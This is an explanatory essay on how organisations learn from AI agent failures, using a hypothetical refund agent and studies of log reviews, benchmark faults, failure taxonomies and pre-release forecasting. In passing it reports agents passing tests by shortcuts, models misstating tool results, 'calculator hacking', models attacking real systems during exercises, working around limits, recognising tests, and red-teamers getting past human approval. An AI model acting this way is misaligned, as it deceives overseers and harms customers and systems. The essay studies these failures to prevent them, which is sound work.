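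Wu's record gives some support to both sides. Every failure that came back had received only a narrow fix. For example, Wu added a missing line of code to one program, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into a general rule and had software enforce it everywhere, the failure had not recurred by the end of the study. But some of those rules were only weeks old by then, and new silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each in a different form.

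Tests built from past incidents are worth having, but passing them mainly shows that known failures have become less common. The shop could use 16 of its 22 overpayments to improve the agent and keep six for a final test. The shop would also need cases that look different from these overpayments, such as customers asking for store credit they aren't owed, to find out whether the agent is still too generous. It should also track the total amount the agent gives away, since Seymour Cash's refunds rose while discounts fell.

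### What stays unpublished

The published cases are probably not typical. Each describes failures that somebody noticed, understood at least in part, and did something about. An organisation that supervised its agent and found nothing, or whose fixes failed, has less to write about and may prefer not to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported on their own models, and Wu reported on a system built together with a Claude model. That model helped write the post-mortems and drafted the paper.

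Some failures are missing from these reports because nobody knows about them. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could notice some of its model's unwanted actions because the model's messages to users described them. Actions left out of those messages would be harder to find. Wu notes that the 22 failures exclude any that were still undetected when the study ended.

This is also why the number of incidents in a case report can't be turned into a failure rate. If each of Wu's 40 jobs had run once a day for eight weeks, there would have been about 2,200 runs, and 22 incidents would suggest a 1% failure rate. But a single incident could spoil many runs, the study leaves out failures that were immediately obvious, and an unknown number of others may never have been found.

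## What failed runs show that successful runs do not

The case reports all begin with something going wrong, which is a good place to start because each failure shows a limit of the agent. One run in which the refund agent sent a customer's order details to another customer is enough to show that it can make this mistake, which 340 successful runs could not rule out. Failures are also fewer than successes, so a small team can read all of them.

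Failed runs are enough for some purposes. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, and that the main risk is missing an incident. But the shop also wants to know why runs fail, and for that it has to know what the agent does in successful runs.

The best-known case for studying success comes from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher who works on safety in fields such as aviation and health care. He uses the name Safety-I for the usual approach, in which safety means the absence of accidents and investigators look for the cause of each one. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to get things right under varying conditions, so researchers study ordinary work. In his view, people usually succeed because they keep adjusting to missing information, time pressure and awkward cases, and the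 same adjustments occasionally lead to failure. An investigator who reads only accident files may find a shortcut and call it the cause, without noticing that people take it every day and that it usually works. The shortcut may still be unsafe, but it can't explain the accident by itself.

### Behaviour that failed and successful runs share

The shop's reviewers note two suspicious behaviours in the 60 failed runs. In 48, the agent repeated a tool call, and in 45, it paid or promised a refund before checking the customer's payment record. Once the reviewers also go through the 340 successful runs, repeated calls no longer look like the slightly bigger problem.

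| Behaviour | In 60 failed runs | In 340 successful runs | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a tool call | 48 (80%) | 272 (80%) | 15% | 15% |
| Acts before checking the record | 45 (75%) | 34 (10%) | 57% | 5% |

Repeated calls are equally common in failed and successful runs, so they don't predict failure. Spending a month getting rid of them would have saved the shop some computing costs but probably prevented no failures. Runs in which the agent acted before checking were about 12 times as likely to fail as the rest. Of these 79 runs, 45 failed, compared with 15 of the other 321.

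Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in each group before calculating the ratio. If a supposed failure mode is more common in successful runs, they suspect a bad definition, a faulty test or some other strong influence on the outcome. They also warn against treating the ratio as proof of a cause. For example, orders with several items might be harder to refund correctly and also make the agent more likely to act early. The reviewers can check this by looking only at such orders. If those runs fail about equally often with and without the early action, the shop should look at how the agent handles several items.

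A reviewer who knows that a run failed will look harder for something wrong with it, which can bias the counts, so it helps to mix the logs of failed and successful runs and hide the outcomes. The shop can read a random 60 of the 340 successes instead of all of them. It could expect to find about six cases of acting early in that sample, against 45 in the failed runs, and a difference that large is easy to see. Counting is much less useful for the rarer failure modes. The agent used the wrong currency in only one run, so almost anything it did in that run would appear in "100%" of the wrong-currency failures.

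### Comparing two runs of the same task

A reviewer who has only one failed run can instead compare it with a successful run of the same task to find where the two diverge.

In run 203, for example, the agent refunded the list price of an item bought with a discount code. The reviewer compares its log step by step with the log of a successful run, such as run 177, in which another customer returned one discounted item and the agent had the same instructions. In both runs, the agent reads the message, checks the deadline and opens the order record, which shows the list price of €40 at the top and the discount further down. In run 177, it then opens the payment record, sees that the customer paid €32, and refunds that amount. In run 203, it enters €40 in the refund tool without opening the payment record.

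From run 203 alone, the reviewer would probably have concluded that the agent overlooked the discount, and she might have added a reminder about discounts to its instructions. But nothing in the log of run 177 suggests that the agent noticed the discount in that order record either. It got the amount right because the payment record already had the discount taken off. A better fix is to make the refund tool block any payment until the agent has opened the payment record. This would also help with vouchers and other reductions that the instructions don't mention.

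Two real cases never match exactly, and their logs will differ in ways that don't matter, such as the order of two lookups. It helps to compare a failure with three or four successes and look for a step that every success contains and the failure lacks. The shop can also rerun the failed case ten times in a test system. If six succeed, the reviewer has six successful runs of the same case to compare with the failure, and she knows the agent can handle the case, but not reliably. To test her explanation, she can restart the failed run just before the refund, as Anthropic did with its incidents, but with the payment record added.

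If the agent fails every time, the reviewer can compare a failed run with a different agent's run, or with a record of how an employee handled the same request.

### A study of 900 logs

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined successful and failed runs together. The runs came from three models (Granite 4 Small from IBM, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek V3.1) on ten office-like tasks, such as creating files, extracting lines from a text, analysing tables of data and querying a database. For each model and task, Roig drew 30 logs at random from about 240, for a total of 900. Roig read and coded them by hand, using open coding, because earlier attempts to have language models analyse logs had produced plausible patterns that didn't always hold up.

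The results for each task add up to 624 successes and 276 failures. DeepSeek succeeded in 261 of its 300 runs, Maverick in 217 and Granite in 146. Roig found four recurring patterns of failure. The last column of the table shows what the agents did when they succeeded at similar tasks.

| Pattern | Example from a failed run | What happened in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without checking the data | The agent keeps guessing the names of database columns | It looks up the names, often after a first wrong guess |
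| Too much helpfulness | A company isn't in the database, so the agent uses one with a similar name | It confirms that the company is missing and reports 0 |
| Distraction by irrelevant data | The agent multiplies order amounts by a price from a table it doesn't need | It adds up the order amounts |
| Breakdown under load | The agent copies a large file into its program and gets stuck repeating itself | The program opens the file directly |

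Some of the behaviour in the middle column also occurs in successful runs. DeepSeek often copied a whole data file into its program and still got the right answer. In one task, the agent had to count the customers in a file and calculate their average age. In 21 of its 22 successes, Maverick started with a wrong column name, which typically gave an average age of zero or no customers. It then read its output, recognised that the result couldn't be right, and looked up the correct name.

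Comparing runs can also narrow down what the mistake was. In another task, the agent had to retrieve seven specific lines from a long text. Granite failed six times by reading a long stretch of the file and picking out the lines without line numbers. DeepSeek also read long stretches in four of its runs, but it turned on the file tool's line numbers and succeeded every time. A reviewer who had seen only Granite's failures might have forbidden the agent to read more than a few lines at once.

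The study's closest thing to a paired comparison is a database task in which Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. In both successful and failed runs, it began by guessing table names and got an error message. In the successful runs it then looked up how the database was organised, while in the failed ones it went on guessing column names or dropped one of the conditions in the question. In a version of the task with an instruction to begin with the lookup, Granite succeeded in all 30 runs.

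This result shows a weakness in comparing counts, which can only detect behaviour that varies between runs. Granite guessed in both its successful and failed runs, so by the reasoning in the refund example, guessing would have looked harmless. But the failures disappeared when Granite was told to look up the structure first. To learn the effect of a habit that an agent never breaks, the reviewer has to change the habit or look at a different agent, such as DeepSeek, which looked up the structure first and succeeded in all 30 runs. The shop has better evidence that its repeated tool calls are harmless, because the 80 runs without them failed just as often.

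Roig concludes that the ability to recover from errors predicts success better than getting things right at the start. This is partly true by definition, since a run with a serious error can only succeed if the agent recovers, and Roig doesn't report how many errors of each kind the agents recovered from. But some logs show how much recovery matters. In one run, Granite left out a closing bracket in a tool call and used up its remaining 19 turns without fixing it. The error message included an instruction to check the formatting but didn't identify the missing bracket. Roig recommends error messages that suggest what to do next, which the shop could easily add to its refund tool.

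The study's models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so newer ones would probably do better on these tasks. Roig also gives no measure of whether a second reader would have found the same patterns. And some of the failures may be due more to the tasks than to the agents. On a harder database task, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 53% to 88% when the instructions included two hints, one of which was to answer 0 if a company was missing. Without that hint, an agent might reasonably have thought the user meant a similar company.

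### Failures that were the test's fault

Kirgis and colleagues investigated this problem in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. The agent can look up and change bookings but has to follow a written policy. Each of the 50 tasks has an answer key. The team examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored them by the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to complete five times out of five. This score is strict because an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row.

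The team looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and more capable agents did relatively worse. The second sign is useful because an agent that follows the policy exactly will fail if the answer key contradicts the policy. Two language models then judged whether the agent or the task caused the failures, and people checked each task by hand.

The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a booking but not the cabin. When they left out the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. So the average agent failed about 40 of the original 50 tasks, and about 25 of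 those 40 were faulty.

The search could hardly have lowered the score, because it looked only for runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. The number of faulty tasks is also somewhat uncertain. An Amazon group had already checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The two groups agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, for a kappa of 0.64, well below the values for MAST. The language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including several that neither group had flagged. Still, the 20 tasks that both groups flagged would be enough to distort any list of failure modes based on the 50 tasks.

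The shop should therefore check whether each failed run was judged correctly before it looks for a cause. If an experienced employee would have handled a case the same way as the agent, the fault may lie in the shop's policy or the accounts.

Agents with similar scores also failed in different ways. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. Kirgis and colleagues used a model to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Many of those runs probably failed the outcome check too and so counted towards the failure rate, but that rate doesn't show whether an agent wrongly turns customers away or gives in to those who insist.

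### Failures among the successful runs

Outcome checks also pass runs that they shouldn't. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from other evaluations. Some agents "fixed" a bug by looking up a later version of the code in the project's history. One agent asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read the answer in accompanying files and never ran the analysis. In a study by METR, the software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the bug fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, often because of code quality.

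Kirgis and colleagues argue that an unexpected route to the right result can still be a failure, because a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. The same applies to a supervised period, because the shop wants to know what will happen once nobody is watching every run. Skipping an identity check may do no harm in one run, but the next person to write in might be using someone else's order number.

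The shop can estimate how many such runs there are by auditing its successes. The reviewers draw 50 of the 340 at random, compare each log with the shop's rules, and find that the agent broke a rule in four of them. That rate of 8% suggests about 27 such runs among the 340, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 19.2%, or roughly 8 to 65 runs. Counting them as failures would raise the shop's estimated failure rate from 15% to about 22%, with a plausible range of about 17% to 31%.

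An audit can change the ranking of failure modes as well as the total. If all four violations were skipped identity checks, the estimate for that mode would rise from six runs to about 33, moving it from fourth place to first, ahead of the 22 overpayments. But the uncertainty is large, and at the low end of the range there would be only 14 skipped checks, so overpayment would still come first.

The unnoticed failures also affect the earlier comparison. The agent acted before checking the record in 34 of the supposedly successful runs, and some of those may have failed unnoticed. If 15 of them did, then 60 of the 79 runs with this behaviour failed, or 76% instead of 57%. The shop would do well to read all 34, but it should keep them separate from the random 50, because including runs chosen for signs of trouble would make the overall failure rate look too high.

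### Rocket launches and heart surgery

Researchers who study organisations have also asked whether people learn more from failure or from success. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed more than 4,600 rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, a period with 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in strategy+business, organisations retained 89% of the knowledge from failures a year later, but only 34% of that from successes. They learned little from near misses.

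The summary illustrates this with the space shuttle. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission. The flight counted as a success, and NASA barely investigated the evidence it provided. The following year the same problem led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven. A commission then went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews.

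However, KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found that heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, which here meant a patient's death. They used ten years of data on 71 surgeons, who had carried out more than 6,500 operations with a new technique. The surgeons did learn more from failures than from successes when the operations were their colleagues'. KC, Staats and Gino suggest that this is because people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did.

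The two findings can both be true, because one concerns organisations and the other individuals. An organisation may set up a commission after a failure, while an individual may decide that the case was hopeless. But the statistics are also a problem. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list both studies among those that relate each outcome to the number of earlier successes and failures. They applied this method to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. Although no learning could have taken place, past failures appeared to significantly reduce the risk of another one.

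This happens because of how past successes and failures are counted. Among attempts made after exactly two failures, each is a success until the third failure ends the group. That failure therefore always comes after the largest number of successes in the group, and the same is true in every other completed group. As a result, the method estimates that past successes lead to failure, and offsets this by estimating that past failures prevent it. Running totals of this kind also break the assumptions of the usual significance tests, so chance results look significant far too often.

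Bennett and Snyder then analysed more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States with a different method, which looks only at the most recent operations. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the risk for the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of roughly 1%. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which used various controls that may reduce the problem. The flaw makes failures look more instructive than they are, so it could explain the launch result more easily than the surgeons' tendency to learn from their own successes.

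Experiments avoid this problem. Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?* describes five experiments with more than 1,600 participants, in which people learned less from failure than from success. Sunkee Lee of Carnegie Mellon University argues that failure probably sets off some processes that help learning and others that hinder it, and that conditions decide which are stronger.

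This evidence bears on the people who read the logs, not on the refund agent, which usually won't improve from one run to the next unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or model. An employee who wrote the agent's instructions is like a surgeon reviewing her own operation, and may be quick to blame an unusual customer or a slow database. The shop can give the failed runs to a colleague who didn't help set up the agent. If failures become rarer as the shop reviews more cases, that alone doesn't show that the reviews are working. A better test is to run the old and new instructions on the same set of past cases.

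The launch study suggests that nobody will examine successful runs unless someone plans for it, because only failures prompt an investigation. At five minutes per log, reading the 60 failed runs takes five hours, and auditing 50 successful ones adds a little over four hours.

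## Failures expected beforehand and failures found in use

Before the agent's first run, the shop's team tried to predict how it would fail. Suppose the team listed 12 failure modes, and seven of them were among the ten that reviewers later found by reading logs. The three unlisted modes accounted for 14 of the 60 failed runs: guessing which order a customer meant, confirming a refund that hadn't gone through, and paying twice. The remaining five modes on the list, such as paying the wrong customer or accepting a forged receipt, didn't occur.

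The list therefore missed almost a quarter of the failures, and the supervised period missed five modes that may still be real.

### How an organisation draws up the list

A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which most of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) used. A team maps the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. It then scores each failure mode, often from 1 to 10, for how frequently it will occur, how much harm it will do, and how hard it will be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and takes precautions against every failure mode whose number is above a chosen cut-off.

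At the refund desk, the steps are reading the message, looking up the order, checking the policy, paying and replying. For the payment step, the team lists overpayment and scores it 3 for occurrence, 4 for severity and 5 for detection, which multiply to 60. For the reply step, the team lists sending another customer's order details and scores it 1, 9 and 8, which multiply to 72.

These numbers are less exact than they look. A severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, and a trivial slip that happens all the time (10 × 2 × 3) would score 60, the same as overpayment. Much of the value probably comes from going through the steps one by one.

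Another method is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a list that drew on both methods. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe how they interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across Microsoft, reviewed code and tried to make existing agents fail. They also considered kinds of agent that nobody had built yet. They identified 27 failure modes and consider ten of them unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17, such as misinterpreted instructions, also affect other AI systems but can do more damage in an agent.

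An organisation can also start from published research. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes, including output that is in the correct format but breaks a business rule. That would cover a refund that the payment tool accepts but the returns policy doesn't allow. Bryan and colleagues warn that their list is not exhaustive and that some of its modes won't apply to a given agent, so someone who knows the job still needs to sort through a published list.

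### Four kinds of surprise

A failure can surprise an organisation even if it was on the list.

| Surprise | Example at the refund desk | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The failure mode wasn't on the list | The agent announces a refund although the payment failed | Add the mode and a test for it |
| A listed mode has a different rate | The team expected overpayments in 1% of runs, but the rate was 5.5% | Reconsider which modes to fix first |
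| A listed mode does more harm | The team expected a misdirected message to reveal an order number, but it also contained a home address | Limit what the agent can see or send |
| A listed mode occurs in an unforeseen situation | The agent handled deadlines well in tests, but not when an order arrived in two parcels | Test more situations |

The distinction helps make sense of two companies' accounts of their own failures. OpenAI called the failures of its long-running model "novel" and said its tests before deployment had not captured them. Anthropic also said its tests had not led it to expect the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises, but it did not consider the failure modes new. It had already seen models reason their way to convenient conclusions, for example when one justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.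 It had also seen a model recklessly search for users' login details.

Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failures can be. The situation also surprised the company, which had never tested an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real.

Whether OpenAI's failures were new depends on the list they are compared with. A model working around its limits to publish something online was missing from OpenAI's tests. Fifteen months earlier, however, Bryan and colleagues had described agents affecting things outside their intended environment, which covers this failure. OpenAI may have meant that the model's persistence was new, since its earlier models usually gave up. Companies also have some interest in the choice of label, because a "novel" failure sounds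 harder to foresee and a "known" one sounds better understood.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories to the company's earlier list after a year of red-teaming agents in use, but the first team didn't necessarily overlook seven kinds of failure. Some of the additions reflect changes in technology. For example, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into production, and a standard way of connecting models to tools had spread. Other additions divide an existing category more finely. "Goal hijacking", which means redirecting what an agent is trying to achieve, was previously part of "agent compromise".

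The failure that the testers exploited most consistently, getting past the person who is supposed to approve the agent's actions, had been on the list from the start. Microsoft says the year confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't say in its announcement which ones were wrong. The evidence also comes from skilled attackers, so it shows what they can achieve but is of little use for estimating how often an agent would fail with ordinary customers.

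### What hospital lists missed

Hospitals have compared such lists with later or existing records of what went wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl et al., 2012) compared the lists that hospital teams had made for two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. The other nine were seven omitted doses and two doses given by the wrong route. The teams' likelihood scores for the failures had little relation to how often staff reported them.

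An omitted dose is an ordinary failure. People may overlook it because going through a process step by step encourages them to ask how each step could go wrong, and they forget that somebody could leave it out. Wu's assistant system had a similar failure when a finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it. The shop can guard against this by asking, for every step, what would happen if the agent skipped it.

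*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) reports a similar result from a UK centre for lung radiotherapy, where the FMEA failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. The lists in the two studies covered 59% and 66% of incidents. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 36% to 79%, but both studies suggest that a careful list can miss a substantial share of incidents.

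A different team might also have written a different list. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found that some of these methods had low reliability. At a clinic for patients on anticoagulant drugs, they compared a version of FMEA with a method based on "what if" questions, and compared both with risks identified by looking back. The shop could do a simple version of this by having two employees write separate lists and then combining them.

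Incident reports are an imperfect standard for judging a list of expected failures. *Identifying hazards for psychological harm in cancer care using incident reports* (2025) warns that they can't show how frequent or important a hazard is, because staff don't report every incident and are more likely to report some kinds than others. The mismatch that Shebl and colleagues found between likelihood scores and reports may therefore be partly due to uneven reporting. A supervised period has an advantage because the software logs every run, whether or not anyone complains, although reviewers may still overlook silent failures.

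*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes how a department can combine the two sources. Staff report incidents, and a safety officer checks those that seem new against the failure modes already in the database. If an incident matches one, the officer links the report to it. The shop could do the same with its logs, using each failure either to add an entry to the list or to improve the estimate for an existing one.

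### Forecasting failure rates by replaying conversations

The likelihood scores in an FMEA are guesses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could measure, before releasing a model, how often it would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For each kind, they used the share of replies that showed it as the forecast. After release, they measured the rates in real use the same way.

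The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent.

The team could compare its forecasts for nine kinds of disallowed content, across three new releases, with tests based on hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

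That difference partly reflects one rare category. Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism, where the prompts produced no misbehaviour from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases across all nine categories and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

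For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The team registered these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but it improved the method after the model's release. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine whose rates changed less, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

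A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how good and how bad they could be. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents results from a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as fact something its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
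| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had performed a search. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. When the researchers later simulated that release, an automated audit of the replies found the behaviour, so the method would have caught it before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

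By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list of expected failures, but its rate was a surprise. The forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change in the rate would have been closer, though still off by a factor of about three.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation had matched real use, the rates should have been about the same, but they often differed. For the largest errors, this mismatch mattered more than changes in what users asked. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference in how their software generated replies, which they have since addressed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the paper has no results from a later release to confirm this.

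Rates also vary while the model stays the same. The typical variation while one model was in use was larger than the typical difference between successive models, although OpenAI also changed instructions and other settings during those periods. If the refund agent's overpayment rate rises from 5% to 7% after an upgrade, the shop should check how much it varied from month to month before the upgrade.

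The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team took this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about three in 100,000 replies. They assumed that the audit would find any kind with at least ten cases among some 700,000 conversations, which would be false for a misbehaviour that the auditing model couldn't recognise.

### Whether a test looks like a test

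A replayed conversation has another advantage over an invented test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues showed complete logs to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. In each group of ordinary tests, the copies identified at least 98.9% of the logs as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, usually when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

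The team also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that the model was being evaluated. This happened in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A third measure was how often the model reasoned about oversight. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

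The shop can apply this by building its tests from real customer messages, with names and addresses removed. A message such as "Customer A requests a refund for Item B outside the permitted period" describes the right problem in a way no customer would write it.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat requires generating only the next reply, but replaying a coding agent's work may require hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on roughly 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the company's Codex agent.

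Another model simulated the tool results. To make them realistic, it was given the original log, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then compared the real ending of a run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

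That is good evidence that the simulated endings look realistic, at least to another model. Replaying a model's own runs also produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. But the paper doesn't give actual rates to compare with its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, so the 92% from chat shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of forecasts for agents.

An organisation also needs past logs to replay, which a shop using its first agent won't have. When the researchers used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For a refund desk, old emails between customers and employees would probably be a better substitute than general public chats.

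### Simulated customers at a bank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to what the shop needs. Nubank, a digital bank with many customers in Brazil, uses agents to handle requests about card delivery and management. Before releasing a new version of an agent, the bank tests it on simulated customers, who respond to what the agent writes. Simulated tools return invented results, so the tests don't touch real accounts.

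The team compared real and simulated conversations for four versions of the delivery agent that had already been in use. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The paper describes the correlation of 0.74 between the scores as high, but four versions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89.0% of the real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22.4% of the simulated ones. This could hide some failures altogether. For example, the refund agent guesses which order a customer means when the customer doesn't specify one, and a simulated customer who explains everything would rarely trigger that failure.

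Simulated conversations revealed problems with Nubank's card management agent before customers could encounter them. When Nubank looked for a new model for the agent, it tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 of these conversations. The model it chose, Qwen3.5, failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. The team reduced these failures by revising the agent's instructions, then tried the new model with real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

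The live result shows that the new version was better than the old one, but not how accurate the screening was. To learn how many good versions it had rejected, Nubank would also have to release some of those that failed the simulation.

Alcobaça and colleagues state that their simulation leaves out the behaviour of the bank's own systems, delays, data that persists between conversations, and side effects. Some of the refund desk's failures came from these sources. In seven of the 22 overpayments, the order database had listed an item twice, and a simulated database would probably have listed it once. In run 140, the agent paid twice because the payment tool timed out, which a simulated tool would do only if somebody had thought to include timeouts.

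### Failures in research papers and in bug reports

Tool and database problems may also be missing from a list based on research. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a list of failure types from 397 failure records in research papers. They then applied it to 1,196 failures that developers described on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code, and added types for failures the list didn't cover. The final list has 65 types.

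| Failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input has the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |

77.3% of the GitHub failures arose while the agent was carrying out the task, compared with 30.7% of those from papers. The papers had larger shares of failures in planning and in the underlying model. The difference remained when the team used only the 22 papers that were empirical studies of language-model agents.

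Li, Bahsoon and Chen say that the two distributions show which failures are visible in each source, not how common they are in use. They explicitly don't claim that researchers worry about planning while real agents break down over tools. A broken tool produces an error message that a developer can post on GitHub, whereas a poor plan may lead to a mediocre result that nobody reports. Many of the records from papers describe failures that researchers had observed, so those records shouldn't be read as forecasts.

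The comparison is still useful to someone writing a list of anticipated failures. If the shop had relied only on papers, it might have considered how the agent would interpret a return but overlooked what happens when the payment service is down. The clearest example is wrongly formatted input, which had 65 cases on GitHub and none in the papers, so the team presumably added it only after reading the GitHub records.

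To check whether the finished list would cover new failures, the team later applied its 65 types, unchanged, to 69 failures from 12 more recent studies, and 68 fitted. That is encouraging, but those failures also came from papers, and the list's general types for cases with unclear details make a fit easier.

How many failures a list covers depends heavily on what the list is for. The team found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, the list for systems with several agents. The same was true of 67% of the failures from papers, so the GitHub figure doesn't show that real use is full of surprises. MAST leaves out many of these failures because it concentrates on how agents work together. The shop's list would therefore have had gaps even if every failure had been one the research literature described.

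### Failures that a short period never shows

All these comparisons support the claim that use reveals failures people didn't foresee. But the hospital studies start with incidents and check them against a list of expected failures, so they can show what the list missed but not which real dangers on the list were missing from the incident reports.

Five of the failures the shop expected didn't happen in the first 400 runs, but they could still happen later. For example, the agent could still pay the wrong customer in up to 0.75% of runs, so the shop shouldn't delete that entry from its list.

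A precaution can also make an entry look unnecessary. If the shop caps refunds and sees no very large overpayments, it should check the log of blocked payments before concluding that the team was wrong to worry about them.

A list of expected failures can appear to cover everything if it is long or vague enough. An entry such as "the agent makes a mistake with money" would cover overpayments, duplicate payments and wrong currencies, but it wouldn't have helped anyone design a test. To judge the list fairly, the shop has to define each failure mode and write down its expected rate before the first run, then leave the list unchanged until comparing it with the failures found in use. Otherwise, a reviewer might decide afterwards that "overpayment" had always included paying twice. It also helps if somebody who didn't write the list decides what counts as a match.

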